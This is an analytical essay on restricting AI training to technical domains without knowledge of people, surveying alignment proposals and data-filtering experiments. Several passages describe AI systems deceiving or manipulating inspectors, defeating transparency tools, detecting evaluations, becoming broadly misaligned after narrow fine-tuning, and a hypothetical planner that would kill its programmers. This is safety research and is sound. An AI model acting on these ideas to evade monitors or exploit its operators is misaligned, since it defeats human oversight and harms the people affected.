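Inner alignment means that training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. The hope here is that a model that never considers anything outside its technical sandbox won't behave dangerously. But the sandbox isn't enough, because a model that thinks only about permitted problems could still design another model that thinks about forbidden ones. Hubinger would therefore also want a guarantee that the model either doesn't optimise for anything or is "myopic", meaning that it chooses each output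 by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. He expects both conditions to be easier to enforce on a model that doesn't represent people.

He divides competitiveness into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead. For STEM AI, this depends on how well machine learning handles technical problems compared with other domains such as language, which was unclear in 2020. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. This is one of the design's biggest drawbacks, because a STEM AI couldn't run a company or talk to customers.

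That drawback matters less for a pivotal act. Hubinger says a design can help by giving its owners a decisive advantage that they use to reduce the danger. One working brain scanner might do that, even if the AI that designed it had no other use.

Elsewhere in the overview, Hubinger doubts that transparency tools would catch a deceptive AI that was trying to defeat them. A STEM AI should be easier to inspect because it has no model of its inspectors. But it lacks that model only while the restriction on its data works, so inspection isn't a fully independent check on the restriction.

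### The case against modelling people

Hubinger refers readers to Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for the reasons to avoid human modelling. Their *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) starts from the difference between what people approve of when they look at something and what they would want on reflection. An AI that models people mostly learns what they approve of.

Suppose planners test an AI on made-up cities before it designs a mass transit system for a new city, and its test designs look good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about planners, the designs probably are good, because a bad one could only look good by luck. But an AI that also knows what planners like to see may have found designs that please them without being good.

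Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good and that good designs always pass inspection. If the AI doesn't model people, its bad designs pass 1% of the time, and a design that passes is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 99%. If human modelling raises the pass rate of bad designs to 60%, even though the inspectors are just as careful, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%.

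Leaving information about people out of an AI's training doesn't completely remove the risk that it will deceive them. Planners who keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the AI slowly select for one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when someone debugs the system, not throughout the system's search for an answer.

They also worry that developers might accidentally reverse a plus or minus sign in the objective of their first powerful AI. That would be bad if the objective were about solving puzzles, but much worse if it were about human preferences. An accurate model of human psychology is also most of what an AI needs to manipulate people, so a fairly small error could turn a system that predicts its operators into one that exploits them. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

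Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models has drawbacks. Someone has to turn a vague wish into a precise task, and an AI that doesn't understand people can't help much with that. Task specifications also contain information about people. Any specification for a transit system reveals something about its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever composed it. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, but they think developers should decide early whether to model humans, since it should be done either very well or not at all.

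### Garrabrant's odds and Shah's replies

In a 2021 discussion of the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant gave "moderate probability" to the claim that a very capable system is significantly easier to align if it works in a field like physics and doesn't model people. He gave a "small but non-negligible" probability to the claim that people could save the world with such systems. He thought developers might be able to build a general AI that solved only physics problems. The plan depends on all three claims, but he still thought it likely enough to work that it deserved a lot of attention.

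His main reason had changed since 2019. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people was helping them or manipulating them. A ban on all human modelling would at least give inspectors a rule they might be able to check.

Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim. He agreed that AI can do some scientific work without modelling people, and gave AlphaFold as an example, but he would bet against it for scientific reasoning in general. An AI can learn reasoning from people much more easily than it can discover reasoning through something like evolution.

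Shah also argued that how much an AI models humans depends mostly on its task, so developers could use human trainers and still get a physics system that knew little about people. Garrabrant persuaded him to qualify this. Trainers reveal little about themselves if they grade only results, such as whether a prediction came true, but they reveal how they think if they also grade the reasoning. Shah guessed that grading the reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics AI by ten (he said he had made the number up) but would hardly matter in a marketing AI.

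Developers who grade the AI's reasoning teach it about people, but without that grading it may learn to reason in ways that nobody can follow. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was greater. He wanted researchers to study both because they are different in kind and far fewer people were working on systems without human models.

Shah thought a STEM AI might well be the lower-risk option while it was only somewhat smarter than people, but he was much more afraid of an arbitrarily smarter one. If it had goals, it would have a reason to acquire resources and therefore to learn about the outside world, and it would quickly find out about people. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on a STEM AI forever.

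In written comments on the 2019 essay, Shah had objected more generally that avoiding human models makes an AI less useful. People have to pick out the behaviour they want from everything an AI could do. Each bit of information about their wishes halves the possibilities, so twenty bits leave about one in a million. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most such information, and a system with that much information about what people want has a model of people. Shah thought avoiding human models made sense mainly if the developer could carry out a pivotal act before anyone else built a more useful system.

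Even then, the AI couldn't predict how society would react, so people would have to supply the plan and use the AI to gain some narrow power, such as a new technology. Shah expected this to be very hard, though he admitted he was relying on intuition. The brain scanner fits his description, and people already have the outline of that plan. Garrabrant, who also mentioned brain scanning, imagined an AI that became very good at problems a computer could in principle solve by brute force, but he didn't know how to get from there to a reliable scanner.

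### Behaviorist AI and epistemic exclusion

Yudkowsky's version of the idea, described on Arbital, is a "behaviorist" AI that can know a great deal about material objects and technology but models minds only in a few simple ways that its makers have approved. The restriction covers the minds of its programmers and of other AIs and, to some extent, its own. His brain-scanning example uses this kind of AI.

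He considers this one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it able to perform a pivotal act. It would make both manipulation and self-improvement harder. But it is also severe. An AI that can't model its programmers has trouble working out what they meant by an instruction, and its makers would still have to solve most of the other problems of controlling a powerful AI.

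Drexler and Hubinger would leave dangerous material out of the training. A behaviorist AI must avoid modeling minds even when it has direct evidence about them, as it would if it studied brain tissue. Yudkowsky uses the term "epistemic exclusion" for the general problem of building an AI that never models a particular part of reality and has no incentive to remove this restriction when it modifies itself. When he wrote, he knew of nobody who had investigated how to do this.

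He illustrates the difficulty with an AI that is excellent at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. The AI must still predict your electricity bill and the noises that come up through the floor, and it will predict these better if some quantity inside it tracks what is in the basement. It may therefore construct something that works as a model of the basement without being labeled as one. The problem also arises in mathematics. A mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime can't add up its digits or multiply 3 by 111.

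It would be much harder to keep an AI from modelling its programmers than from modelling a basement. The programmers choose its problems, write its instructions and switch it off, so they affect nearly everything it sees. An AI with rich data would constantly gain accuracy by modelling them under some other description. Developers would do better to leave out as much data about people as they can, and to rely on a modelling exclusion only where the task makes such data unavoidable.

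### Davidad's test for admissible data

To leave data out, developers need a rule for deciding what is safe to include. Davidad (2022), in *Side-channels*, proposes a strict one. Davidad, the online name of the researcher David Dalrymple, would admit only data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model. (In that model, which physicists abandoned in the 1920s, electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits.)

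If developers isolate the computation properly, with no clock, network or source of randomness, the program can learn about the outside world only from its inputs. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds (our world : octopus world) = old odds × P(data | our world) / P(data | octopus world)

When the data are equally likely in both worlds, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the program is. When the data are a thousand times more likely in our world, the program gains about ten bits of evidence about where it is. The octopus world is one example of many possible worlds, and ideally the data would be equally likely in all of them. Unlike most limits on an AI, this one doesn't depend on the AI being too stupid to get around it.

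Davidad's main example of restricted training is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. It sees only the rules and its own moves, which may be why many people feel that even an arbitrarily strong version wouldn't kill them. Training an AI in a simulator of randomly shaped, semi-rigid objects that obey Newton's laws would be more useful for engineering and somewhat riskier. Training on large collections of web text and YouTube videos falls far short of restricting an AI to one domain.

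A single theorem, such as the one that there are infinitely many primes, passes easily because it is also true in the octopus world. A library of human mathematics doesn't quite pass, because people chose its topics and notation and wrote its comments. Developers could avoid most of this human influence by generating the statements automatically.

Protein structures fail Davidad's test. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and organosilicon octopuses would have no reason to use the same roughly twenty kinds that life on Earth happens to use. The forces that fold the chains also depend on real atomic physics. Yet AlphaFold learned from protein structures without acquiring anything like strategic awareness, so data can fail the test and still be harmless in that respect. Davidad made the test strict partly because he wanted to be able to keep an AI from learning virology and biochemistry as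 well as human psychology.

An AI that designs brain scanners needs to learn biochemistry, but a weaker test of its training data might be enough. Developers could ask whether the data would be just as likely if quite different beings had built the AI in a world with the same physics and biology. Measurements of mouse tissue might pass if the labels and laboratory notes were removed. Measurements of human tissue would still give the AI some evidence about who built it.

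A processor design fails both versions. Its transistors depend on quantum effects that the Bohr model can't explain, and its instruction set reflects decades of commercial history. The design also describes the kind of machine the AI probably runs on, which Yudkowsky includes in big-picture awareness. An abstract logic circuit does much better, because engineers anywhere might want the smallest network of gates that adds two binary numbers. But a commenter on Davidad's post argued that even small conventions, such as how a computer rounds fractions, each reveal a few bits of information. Davidad replied that other beings would probably arrive at many of the same conventions.

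*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a forum post that builds on the test, claims that developers could restrict an AI in this way with no loss of performance. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected that most useful engineering data fail the test. To make faster processors, an AI would need to know in detail how current chip factories work, what other tools are available and how compilers work, probably with samples of code. It would also need an English description of what the customer wants, and preferably a conversation about the trade-offs. A general AI could also design the factory, buy the land and apply for the permits. Byrnes thought that at most a few extremely narrow parts of this work would be the same under different laws of physics. The post's author conceded that this might be a big concern, but still wanted to find out by experiment how much a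 boxed AI could do.

Byrnes is right about the data, and his objection refutes the claim that the restriction has no downside. It is a weaker objection to using a restricted AI for a pivotal act, because people could buy the land, talk to the customers and give the AI its problems with most of the context removed. The proof oracle could work entirely from data that pass the strict test, and an AI designing a brain scanner could learn the geometry of lenses from such data. To teach it about brain tissue, developers would have to use Drexler's metering and estimate what a very capable learner could infer from each item.

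## How well restricted training keeps knowledge out

Drexler and Hubinger had no experimental evidence when they proposed training an AI in a single field. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models from scratch on data with one subject removed, usually part of biology or medicine. Most wanted to prevent misuse, since a model without knowledge of virology is much less help to someone who wants to turn a virus into a weapon. A restricted-domain AI would instead have to lack knowledge of people, computers and AI, but these experiments are still the best evidence on whether omitting a subject from the data leaves a lasting gap in a model's knowledge.

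### Removing hazardous facts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then tested the models with published questions on related but harmless topics. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which let about half back in.

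Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, strict filtering lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strict filter and barely changed with the gentler one. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

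The ignorance also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the models had learned it.

Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's accuracy on questions about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). By the same measure, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% on multiple-choice questions. Filtering did not make Anthropic's model significantly worse at prose,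 code or general knowledge.

Choosing a filter was difficult. The classifier that did best on Anthropic's labelled examples was a large language model with written instructions. But when the researchers added it as a second check, the finished model did slightly better on the weapons questions than with no filtering. They suspect that their labelled examples, which a language model had written, differed too much from real documents. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it also filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found one form of filtering ineffective on that model, gpt-oss.

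Removing individual tokens from training data can keep knowledge out much more effectively than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving biology. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed only the medical tokens, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored at about chance level on two medical exams. They lost a little knowledge of biology and no noticeable amount of other subjects. Both kinds of filter worked better on larger models.

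Rathi and Radford mention an older case that shows how a few words in a document can affect what a model learns. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some quoted a sentence or two of French, and researchers later found that the model could manage basic French. A filter that sorts documents by their main subject would have missed these quotations.

### When the labels are wrong

Any filter makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added a few more errors. They could make up for a poor classifier by having it discard anything remotely suspicious. This removes a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains, though not quite as well.

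Another method is designed to work even if some forbidden text goes unlabelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of a neural network for the forbidden subject. Text labelled as forbidden can change only that part. For some of the permitted text, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part's parameters to zero. Unlabelled text can change the whole network, but unlabelled forbidden text mostly changes the reserved part anyway, because that's where the network already handles the subject.

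The first experiment used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the forbidden subject, and a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the part of the network reserved for Spanish was deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Larger models leaked less, although even the largest model tested was tiny.

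Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took training on another 92 million tokens of biology, compared with only 13 million for a model that had learned biology and then gone through "unlearning", a treatment meant to erase a subject after training. They also compared two ordinary filters. Removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment along with the biology articles left the model knowing less biology than removing the biology articles alone, because the other articles contain a fair amount of it.

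Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own removable module, so one training run can replace several runs on filtered data. In an accompanying post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, they say this works in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but call the research preliminary.

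| Experiment | Largest model | Removed | Effect on the removed subject | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict filter | 6.9 billion parameters | 8–9% of documents | 43.0% to 35.4% on multiple choice; 36.3% to 24.4% without seeing the options | General knowledge 44.9% to 43.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Documents on weapons of mass destruction | 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop |
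| Rathi and Radford, token removal | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | About chance on two medical exams | Slightly worse at biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology, 3.7% of Wikipedia's tokens | 92 million tokens of further training to recover | Equal to losing 5–6% of the computing power |

### Knowledge of people, computers and AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Filtering has done much less to stop models from producing toxic text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

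Knowledge of people is broad and comes from a large share of documents. A novel, a court record and a complaint about a late parcel all describe people who want things and try to get them. A filter that removed all such text from a web corpus would leave very little. Computers are easier to avoid, though they also appear almost everywhere in modern text.

A filter also has to be much more thorough when the forbidden knowledge is simple. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs many particular facts, so a model that is missing 90% of them is probably not much use. Strategic awareness can start from a few facts, such as that AI systems run on computers and that people can switch computers off. Suppose 100,000 documents in a corpus convey that people can switch computers off. The list of technical terms in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant documents in tests. A filter that did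 equally well here would still leave about 2,000 documents, which is more than enough for a model to learn the fact.

*Alignment Pretraining (2026)* comes closest to the filtering that the proposal needs. Its researchers used a list of terms to remove discussion of AI from 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. Models trained without this discussion chose misaligned actions less often, with the rate falling from 40% to 22% on one set of test questions. However, a model's behaviour can improve even if it still has knowledge of what an AI is. The researchers also found that adding text about well-behaved AI systems worked far better than removing text about bad ones, which gives companies that build general-purpose models a good reason to teach them more about AI.

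Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers. Rathi and Radford suggest removing descriptions of the tests and monitoring that developers use to catch such behavior. Either change would leave a general-purpose model knowing somewhat less about how to work against its developers, but it would still know about people and off switches.

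Developers of a restricted-domain AI would do better to start with nothing and add only what the task needs, as Drexler proposed. Protein models already work this way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models (2026)* tests filtering on ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences. The researchers still have to worry about dangerous biology, but the training data has no unrelated text, such as court records, for them to remove.

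A model can use information people give it even if its training data left that information out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Similarly, if an engineer tells a restricted-domain AI why the laboratory needs a brain scanner, the AI can use that explanation in its reasoning, however carefully its developers chose the training data. Drexler's knowledge metering therefore has to cover the tasks people give the AI.

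Teaching a model false information is a poor substitute for withholding the real information. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents full of invented biology, hoping to lower their test scores further, but the scores of the filtered models often went up. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit hints in the test questions. This result is probably a reason not to train an AI on a fictional account of its makers.

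Rathi and Radford found that filtering from the start of training keeps a model from learning most of the forbidden subject. *DETER* (2026), which studies a related way to suppress a subject during training, reports their finding that starting later weakens the effect. Filtering is much less useful once a model has already learned about the world.

### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers train language models only on text written up to a chosen year. Historians want models that use the language and ideas of a period, and economists want forecasts that don't depend on hindsight. A date is a much clearer boundary than a subject because a document from 1905, for example, can't describe a microprocessor. These models are therefore a good test of the proposal.

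Later knowledge has leaked into models meant to learn only from old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in earlier models. One trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google" because the scans contained them. Another, called talkie, with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930, could name the American president of 1936. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie could also give the dates of Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

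Luo and colleagues took more care with their own model, TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and later editors' notes from the text. They also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have contained modern vocabulary.

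Teaching the model to answer questions could also have let in modern ideas, because developers usually do this with examples written by people or other language models. Luo and colleagues instead took every answer from an old document and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". A modern language model still wrote some of the questions, which people then checked. The base model in *Wieszcz-XIX (2026)*, a project with Polish texts from before 1918, avoids the problem because it only continues passages and doesn't answer questions.

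To see whether the cutoff held, Luo and colleagues measured how improbable the wording of descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 was under their model. Improbability rose for events after the cutoff, while a modern model showed little change over the whole period. The restriction clearly had a large effect, but the researchers don't claim to have removed every leak. A few stray facts would hardly show up in an average over so many events.

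The restriction considerably reduced the models' ability. On a set of easy school science questions with a chance score of about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, talkie 55.8% and a modern model with only 4 billion parameters 77.4%. Some of this difference is unfair to the old models because the questions assume modern knowledge. *Introducing talkie* compares talkie with a twin of the same design, trained with the same computing power on modern web text. It reports that the twin did better on average, but that removing the anachronistic questions roughly halved its lead on tests of knowledge. Talkie was about as good as the twin at basic language and arithmetic. Talkie's makers attribute much of the remaining gap to poor scans and a different mix of subjects.

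A perfect training cutoff at 1913 would keep out knowledge of computers, but not knowledge of people or the idea of dangerous machines. Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* describes a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would come to dominate humanity. An AI that had read only books from before the cutoff would know about bribery, blackmail and war, and could infer a good deal from this if it ever learned that it was a machine.

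### Working out what no document says

Filtering training documents one at a time can miss facts that a model can work out by combining them. Inferring a fact that no training document states from hints scattered over many of them is called out-of-context inference. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were strong models at the time. They trained a model further on documents that gave only the distances between other cities and a city identified by a code name. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or being given the distances in the prompt.

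Someone with a globe could find the city using three of these documents. One distance places it somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. The model was not given the three distances together when it answered, so it must have combined them during training. In other experiments, models learned from single coin tosses that a coin was biased, and from pairs of numbers which function connected them. The models were unreliable on complicated patterns, and smaller ones did worse.

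A little arithmetic shows why hints are hard to filter. Suppose a restricted-domain AI starts with odds of a million to one against the idea that beings of a certain kind built it. Suppose also that 10,000 independent documents each carry 0.002 bits of evidence for the idea. The evidence adds up to 20 bits, and each bit doubles the odds:

new odds = old odds × 2^(10,000 × 0.002) = (1 : 1,000,000) × 2^20 ≈ 1.05 : 1

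The idea is now about as likely to be true as false. Yet each document was only 0.14% more likely to occur if the idea was true, so no reviewer would have had a reason to remove any single document. Davidad's test avoids this problem by allowing no evidence at all, while a filter that allows tiny amounts has to track the total evidence across documents.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the documents came in groups of ten that repeated the same hint, they would supply only 2 bits of evidence, and the odds would still be 250,000 to one against. The odds would be the same for a learner that extracted only a tenth of the evidence. With 20,000 independent documents, the odds would be about a million to one *in favour*. The learner must also be able to form the idea. Treutlein's models had read about Paris and knew where it was, but an AI that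 had seen only lenses and nerve cells would have to invent the notion of a programmer before it could collect evidence for one.

*Subliminal Learning* (2025) showed that training data can pass on a trait it never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues had a language model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquired the preference too. This worked only when both models started from the same or closely related weights, so it's less of a threat to an AI that developers train from scratch. Out of concern that a model could infer forbidden knowledge, Rathi and Radford tested a filter that hides forbidden tokens from the model altogether. A milder version, which lets the model read the tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, suppressed medical knowledge less durably. As of 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*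 still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on a great deal of ordinary biology but evidently didn't infer much virology from it, since they did no better than chance when they weren't shown the answer options. This is mildly reassuring, but they were weak models even for 2025. An AI that could design a brain scanner would have to be very good at inferring how things work from indirect measurements, and that skill would probably apply to more than brain tissue. For a similar reason, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* expects heavy filtering of language models to help for a while at best and to fail once models become more capable. However, O'Brien is writing about open models that anyone can retrain or supply with documents, and the owners of a restricted-domain AI could prevent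 both.

### Measuring what a model knows about itself

Researchers mostly measure situational awareness by asking models questions. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, has more than 13,000 questions that test whether a model can state facts about itself, recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user, and follow instructions that depend on knowing which model it is. All sixteen models in the original study scored above chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

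In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. General-purpose models have since become much more capable, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes self-recognition in leading models as robust. Whatever their exact level of self-recognition, these models can identify themselves as AI systems and explain what it would mean to switch one off, so they clearly fail Yudkowsky's standard for a system without big-picture awareness.

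A restricted-domain AI would be harder to examine. If it can't read English, it will fail every question in the dataset, whatever it has inferred. Inspectors could look at its internal activity instead. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of their filtered models and found that it could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model. So the models could register that a text was medical even though they had learned little medicine. Inspectors could use a probe to check whether a restricted-domain AI's internal activity reflects, say, which engineer wrote a task. A positive result would be alarming, but a negative one would be weaker evidence, because the AI might represent the engineer in a form that the probe can't detect.

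Another test is to teach a copy of the AI the forbidden subject and measure how long it takes to learn. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that relearns slowly probably lacks the knowledge, while one that recovers it after a few training steps still had it but did not show it. A restricted-domain AI would fail the test if its copy picked up the idea of a programmer from a handful of examples. The inspectors should destroy the copy afterwards.

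### Why narrow fine-tuning doesn't make a narrow model

It would be much cheaper to start with a general-purpose model and train it further on one technical field until it did nothing else. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change what a model usually does, but it mostly leaves the old knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that had learned hazardous biology and then undergone a treatment that scrambles their internal response to it. Fine-tuning these models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons brought much of the knowledge back. It did not produce that knowledge in models that had never been trained on the hazardous material.

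Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaws. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and acted deceptively. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

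In the variation on the experiment that is most relevant to restricted-domain AI, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This time the model didn't become misaligned. Because the code was the same, the difference must have come from how the model interpreted the assistant's reasons for writing it. The model could only respond to those reasons because it already had detailed knowledge of how people behave and what they intend, which a restricted-domain AI should lack.

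In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to different kinds of character. The pattern that mattered most to the misalignment was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious people. Fine-tuning on bad answers in one field had strengthened this pattern across fields. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour, but it would not have removed the model's knowledge of dubious people.

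Developers who want to turn a general model into a narrow one have a better option, which resembles Drexler's distillation. Rathi and Radford describe work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a trained model and then trained a fresh network to imitate that model. The fresh network could match one trained only on permitted data. However, the networks had at most 500 million parameters, and the method can only leave out knowledge that no longer appears in the first model's outputs. To produce a model that designs brain scanners this way, developers would first have to keep knowledge about people out of everything a general-purpose model outputs, including its designs.

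## Whether hard technical problems require planning about the wider world

Keeping information about people and computers out of an AI's training data won't help if hard technical work itself teaches the AI to plan around its operators. Every bundle of abilities in P would then also be in D. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 conversation disagreeing about whether technical work does teach this.

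### Ngo's case for science without goals

Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less agentic. If developers trained it mainly to make predictions, it would lack most of the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals. He considered people a misleading example, because evolution shaped them to survive in a harsh environment and compete within a tribe, and did very little to make them good at science. He therefore expected it to be easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world.

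Ngo also mentioned the "genomic bottleneck". Children don't inherit what their parents know, so they have to learn about the world themselves, and he thought this had made people both better at unfamiliar tasks and more agentic. Neural networks don't have to go through this bottleneck. His evidence from actual AI was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but lost track of what it was doing in long texts. He said he would be less optimistic if developers had first had to train such models to act in complex environments. Developers have since done a lot of this training, so GPT-3 is now weaker evidence.

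Yudkowsky agreed about evolution but said Ngo would overestimate how far an AI's science could advance without the other abilities. People have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, so they design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes. He thought people prove theorems with the same reasoning their ancestors applied to stone handaxes and to each other, so an AI that learned mathematics deeply enough might also be close to learning how to manipulate people. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead to the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

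Ngo suggested that an AI might have only a little of the ability to plan its effects on the world. For example, it might run experiments competently for a few days but forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky answered that asking someone in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is hardly easier than asking for a hundred million, because the difficulty is in being able to make any at all. He also recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then coped with about 4,000. (He still recommended a short memory as one precaution among several.)

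They also disagreed about self-knowledge. Ngo expected an AI to have great trouble developing a model of itself unless training pushed it in that direction. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that needs a model of itself to do science, and also about one that is merely close to having such a model. If a self-model were even slightly useful for the technical problem, training might produce one somewhere among the network's unreadable numbers.

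### Yudkowsky's case that good plans are dangerous

Ngo asked about an AI that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that this restriction changes very little. If an AI designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference between it sending DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person retyping them into an email. He argued that a good plan leads from the present to a particular result, and that to find one the AI has to search through what different actions would cause. He called this consequentialism and said it comes from "the work you're trying to do", whatever kind of system does it.

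To separate the danger from psychology, he asks people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine will output instructions for those nanomachines. It is a fact about the world that killing the programmers would produce more paperclips, and any sufficiently strong search for paperclips will find it.

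Ngo then proposed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations, describing how to get from a made-up situation to a given goal. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible to describe and might be somewhat safer. But he objected that anyone could give it a description of the real world, and it would then be the dangerous planner he had been talking about, without any internal change. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, pointed out that it would still only describe plans, not carry them out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said the planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from carrying them out.

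In Ngo's last version, an AI spends 99% of its time on the technical problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished working out how to do it.

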